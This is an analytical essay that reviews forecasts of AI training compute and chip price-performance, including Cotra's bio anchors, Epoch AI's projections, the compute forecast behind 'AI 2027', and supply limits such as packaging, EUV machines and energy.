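Cotra also assumed a ceiling on hardware improvement, which Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* describes as about a millionfold improvement over 2020 from smaller transistors, specialized chips and greater economic efficiency. A millionfold improvement is 20 doublings, which would take 50 years at one doubling every 2.5 years, so the ceiling has almost no effect on forecasts for the next two decades.

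The assumed 32 percent is within the long-run range of 30 to 40 percent a year for AI chips. The forecast for the size of training runs also looks good at first. For 2025, Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations and that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion:

4 × 10^17 × 1 billion = 4 × 10^26 operations

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations. Cotra's forecast was close to this because two errors mostly canceled out. She assumed too few operations per dollar and too much spending. At the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, more than three times what she assumed, so the hardware for a run of that size cost about $350 million.

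Cotra's central forecast for transformative AI was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a retrospective blog post, finds that most of the disputed assumptions held up but that this date no longer seems plausible. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a later model by Tom Davidson that set its compute requirement the same way Cotra did and predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating his model for this moves its forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

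### Epoch AI, 2022: a ceiling from transistor size

In 2022 Epoch AI predicted that GPUs would stop getting faster sometime between 2027 and 2035. In its data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, transistor size and the number of cores explained nearly all the progress. Epoch extended each trend to its limit. Transistors could shrink only to about 0.7 nanometers, and the number of cores could grow only until each core had the fewest transistors it could work with.

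In the median result, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and GPUs stop gaining cores around 2033. The fastest GPU then does between 10^14 and 10^15 operations per second on 32-bit numbers.

Those dates are still in the future, but the method has a serious weakness. Epoch treated the technology node's name as the transistor's size because the two had moved together in the past. On imec's roadmap, gates are still 42 nanometers apart at the node called A5, or 0.5 nm. Chip makers can therefore pass "0.7 nm" without making transistors close to the size of an atom.

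The ceiling also excludes most of what has recently made AI chips faster. It applies to 32-bit arithmetic without matrix units and does not account for stacked transistors. Nvidia's B300 already does 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers in its matrix units. That is above Epoch's range but does not contradict the forecast, which covers a kind of arithmetic that AI now makes little use of.

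Epoch seems to have made an error in converting the ceiling into price-performance. It gives 10^22 to 10^23 operations per dollar over three years of use, but that is the total for one GPU. If the GPU costs $10,000, a dollar buys 10^18 to 10^19 operations. Epoch's researchers said in a discussion of *Predicting GPU performance* on the forum LessWrong that they had wanted to forecast price-performance but found prices too hard to predict.

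### The compute forecast behind "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked out how much computing power the companies in the scenario would have, and split the growth of the world total into two parts:

1.35 (performance per area of silicon) × 1.65 (area of silicon produced) ≈ 2.25-fold a year

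The growth factor of 1.35 a year extrapolates an Epoch AI trend in performance per area of silicon, which is a different quantity from price-performance. Dean checked it against the chips Nvidia was likely to sell. A Rubin GPU would have six times the 16-bit speed of an H100 on about 2.4 times as much silicon, so performance per area would rise 2.5-fold in three years, or about 1.35-fold a year.

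The 1.65 comes from the expected growth of packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Dean also expected the leading AI company to use a rising share of the world's chips, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. On a log scale, better chips account for 37 percent of the world's compute growth in this forecast and 25 percent of the leading company's.

The world's total AI compute has stayed close to the forecast so far. Dean expected the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated more than 15 million in early 2026. Training runs have been smaller than forecast. Dean's table has a run of 4 × 10^27 operations ending in February 2026, but Epoch's highest estimate is less than a quarter of that, for a model released seven months later. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* similarly found compute growth mostly on pace, with the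 largest training run as a possible exception.

The dates in the scenario depend much more on how much AI speeds up AI research than on how fast chips improve. In Dean's tables, research moves at 4 times its normal speed in early 2027 and 2,000 times by the end of that year, while chips improve by about 35 percent a year.

Changes to this assumption have moved the group's forecasts by years. In December 2025 it pushed back its date for fully automated coding by three to five years, mainly because it had changed how it modeled AI's effect on research. By April 2026 one of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had brought the median date forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November the group announced in the title of its latest update that the "intelligence explosion" would probably come in 2027 after all.

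The AI Futures Project has lowered its compute forecast since 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, gives the 2025 projection as 435 gigawatts of AI computing worldwide by 2030. A draft by Europe 2031 gives the revised figure as 300 gigawatts. The AI Futures Project therefore seems to expect less hardware than it did in 2025, but automated research at nearly the same date.

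Forecasts in gigawatts need a conversion, because they measure electrical power and leave out improvements in performance per watt. Europe 2031 expects about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to grow to 370 by 2031, a 12-fold increase. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of AI supercomputers rises 34 percent a year. If that continues for five years, computing power grows much more than 12-fold:

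12.3 × 1.34^5 ≈ 53-fold, or 2.2-fold a year

### Epoch AI's projections to 2030

Epoch AI mostly extends measured trends instead of writing a scenario. It estimates that training compute is growing 5-fold a year, training costs 3.5-fold, and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, and it expects growth to continue through 2030. Its *AI 2030* argues that there can be enough money, chips, data and energy for this, and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most likely reasons the growth trend would break.

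Another Epoch AI analysis, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing hardware adds about a year to the time between deciding to build it and having it ready. OpenAI has over $15 billion of hardware, and its value has been growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing faster than the total hardware for a while if OpenAI devoted a larger share of it to them.

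The largest known data centers suggest a slowdown. Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If the computing power of the largest data center kept doubling every seven months from November 2026, it would reach the equivalent of about 6 million H100s by then. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a data center that large would probably have to be under construction already.

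### A five-year sensitivity test

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of hardware rate matters. Suppose the amount that companies spend on AI chips doubles every year for five years, which multiplies it by 32. The compute they buy in a year then grows by

32 × (1 + yearly gain in performance per dollar)^5

The table uses three rates. One is 20 percent a year, a pessimistic but realistic case based on AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), which found that the price of the cheapest computing fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years. That means computing per dollar grew 15 to 26 percent a year. The other two rates are Epoch AI's older and newer estimates for AI chips.

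| Gain in performance per dollar | Compute after 5 years, spending doubles yearly | Compute after 5 years, spending flat |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 80 times today's | 2.5 times |
| 37% a year | 154 times | 4.8 times |
| 49% a year | 235 times | 7.3 times |

If spending doubles each year, the fastest case ends with three times as much compute as the slowest. Compute in the slowest case still grows 2.4-fold a year (2 × 1.2), so it reaches the fastest case's final level, 235 times today's, only about 15 months later.

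The forecast depends more on the assumed growth in spending than on the assumed rate of hardware improvement. At the middle hardware rate, compute grows 37-fold in five years if spending rises 50 percent a year, and 471-fold if spending rises 150 percent a year.

If spending stops growing, better hardware becomes the only source of growth in the compute that companies buy each year. The slowest case then needs almost 11 years to reach 7.3 times today's level, six years later than the fastest. (Installed capacity would still grow for a while even without better chips, because each year's purchases add to the chips already in use.)

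AI compute has been through a long period of slow growth like this before. OpenAI found that the compute used for notable AI results doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. It suspected that this was partly because researchers were willing to spend only so much.

Spending can't double every year for much longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Doubling every year would bring this to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Dean forecast $600 billion of spending on AI data centers worldwide in 2026, which would grow to $19 trillion over the same period, more than half the yearly output of the US economy. The rate of hardware improvement should therefore matter more toward the end of a five-year forecast than at the start.

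### Which limits bind before 2030?

Packaging and memory already limit how many AI chips companies can make. Power, money and the supply of chip-printing machines could become the main limits before 2030. The physical limits of transistors are much further away.

Epoch AI cites a 2021 analysis by the blogger Veedrac, which found that transistor density could probably still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending partly on stacking. At one doubling every three years, that would take 13 to 20 years. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* adds that transistors had kept shrinking better than its author expected, and that claimed physical limits often exclude much of the improvement that is theoretically possible. Each step in shrinking transistors costs more and yields a smaller gain, which is a more immediate problem than physical limits.

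**Energy per operation.** Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, as Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* explains. If the energy gets too low, random heat motion can flip a transistor by itself. There is also a theoretical minimum, the Landauer limit, for erasing one bit of information:

minimum at room temperature ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

Nvidia's B200 uses about 4.4 × 10^-13 joules per 16-bit operation, 150 million times the Landauer limit, which is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature. Even if each operation erases 1,000 bits, the chip uses 150,000 times the minimum. Closing that gap would take 45 years if energy per operation halves every 2.6 years. Real circuits will stop improving well before then, because they need a safety margin against thermal noise and use a lot of energy to move data. Still, nothing suggests that the Landauer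 limit will constrain chips by 2030.

**Packaging and memory.** TSMC's CoWoS process joins logic dies and high-bandwidth memory in one package. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. AI companies could get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, but they already had nearly all the packaging and memory, so getting more of those required suppliers to expand. Dean expected both to double each year, then lowered the growth to 1.65-fold to allow for harder manufacturing, such as taller memory stacks.

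The most advanced chips need machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Europe 2031 forecasts about 700 of these machines by 2031. If they made only AI chips from 2026 on, they could produce 780 to 870 gigawatts' worth. Growing from 30 to 370 gigawatts of AI chips would take about 40 percent of that capacity. The energy-analysis firm Enverus expects AI's share of EUV capacity to rise only from 20–25 percent in 2025 to about 30 percent in 2030, which would supply roughly 230 to 260 gigawatts. One of the two forecasts must be wrong, unless AI chip makers get much more out of each machine.

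Enverus also forecasts lower production, with AI chip output reaching 25 gigawatts in 2030 in its base case and a range of 18 to 35. Even if production were 25 gigawatts in each of the five years from 2026, the total would reach 155 gigawatts, less than half of Europe 2031's figure. The two forecasts may differ in how they count power, since a data center also needs electricity for cooling and networks, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

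Pilz and colleagues calculate that on past trends, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, about 30 times what Colossus needed in March 2025. They think companies can probably get the chips and the money. More efficient chips allow computing power to grow faster than the electricity supply. Epoch AI reports forecasts that Anthropic's and OpenAI's power capacity will grow 2.5- to 3-fold in 2026, and expects their computing power to grow about fourfold. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* finds that bottlenecks have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that investment in removing them could allow faster growth after 2030.

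Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1 percent of the largest economy's output. Nobody knows the true limit, which depends on how much AI earns. Investors could also lose confidence and stop increasing their spending long before any physical limit applies.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that chip supply would allow a single training run of about 9 × 10^29 operations by 2030, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. If training compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, it would reach the central estimate almost exactly at the end of 2030, so any delay would push it past that date. Epoch also estimates that speed would limit a run to between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 operations, because a model has to finish each training step before starting the next, and adding chips can't shorten that sequence indefinitely.

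### Can AI speed up chip progress?

All these forecasts could be too low if AI starts to improve chips faster than people do. AI systems could try many more designs in simulation, tailor a chip to a single model, or search factory data for the causes of defects. Better chips would then run more AI systems, which could design still better chips.

So far, the forecasts offer little evidence that AI has begun to speed up hardware progress. Dean expected leading AI companies to automate the design of specialized chips in 2027. The early signs in 2025 were that OpenAI had hired experienced designers of Google's TPUs and planned its own first chip. These show that OpenAI wanted custom chips, but not that AI speeds up chip design. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project also found that AI was speeding up software research less than it had predicted, and software is much easier to automate than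 chip manufacturing.

Even in a scenario with superhuman AI researchers by late 2027, Dean expected only a small effect on hardware that year. The average new chip would have 2.4 times the H100's performance per area instead of 2.2 times, a 9 percent gain that normal progress would produce in less than four months.

The effect is small because a finished design still needs masks, wafers, packaging and a data center. Dean put the growth of TSMC's advanced production capacity at about 15 percent a year. New manufacturing processes take even longer, since researchers have to make and measure test wafers, then repeat the experiment. In 2026 imec pushed back its expected date for stacked CFET transistors by three years. Faster research would have brought the date forward, although one roadmap is weak evidence about the whole industry.

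The AI Futures Project left hardware research and production out of its December 2025 model. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepts that hardware work has longer lead times than software but thinks a year might be enough for automation to make a substantial difference. This was one of the main reasons Lifland raised the estimated chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43 percent to 60 percent. The adjustment is based on Lifland's judgment about very capable future AI rather than on measurements of what AI does for chip makers now.

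AI can help much sooner with software than with hardware, because software that uses chips more efficiently requires no new factory. New chip designs on existing nodes would come next, and new kinds of transistor last. Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress in performance per dollar from the start of 2029, so that each year brings two years' worth of gains. If the normal rate is 37 percent a year, a dollar would buy 1.9 times as much computing at the end of 2030 as it would have otherwise (1.37² ≈ 1.9). That would be unusually fast progress for the chip industry, but it would add slightly less compute by then than one extra doubling of spending.
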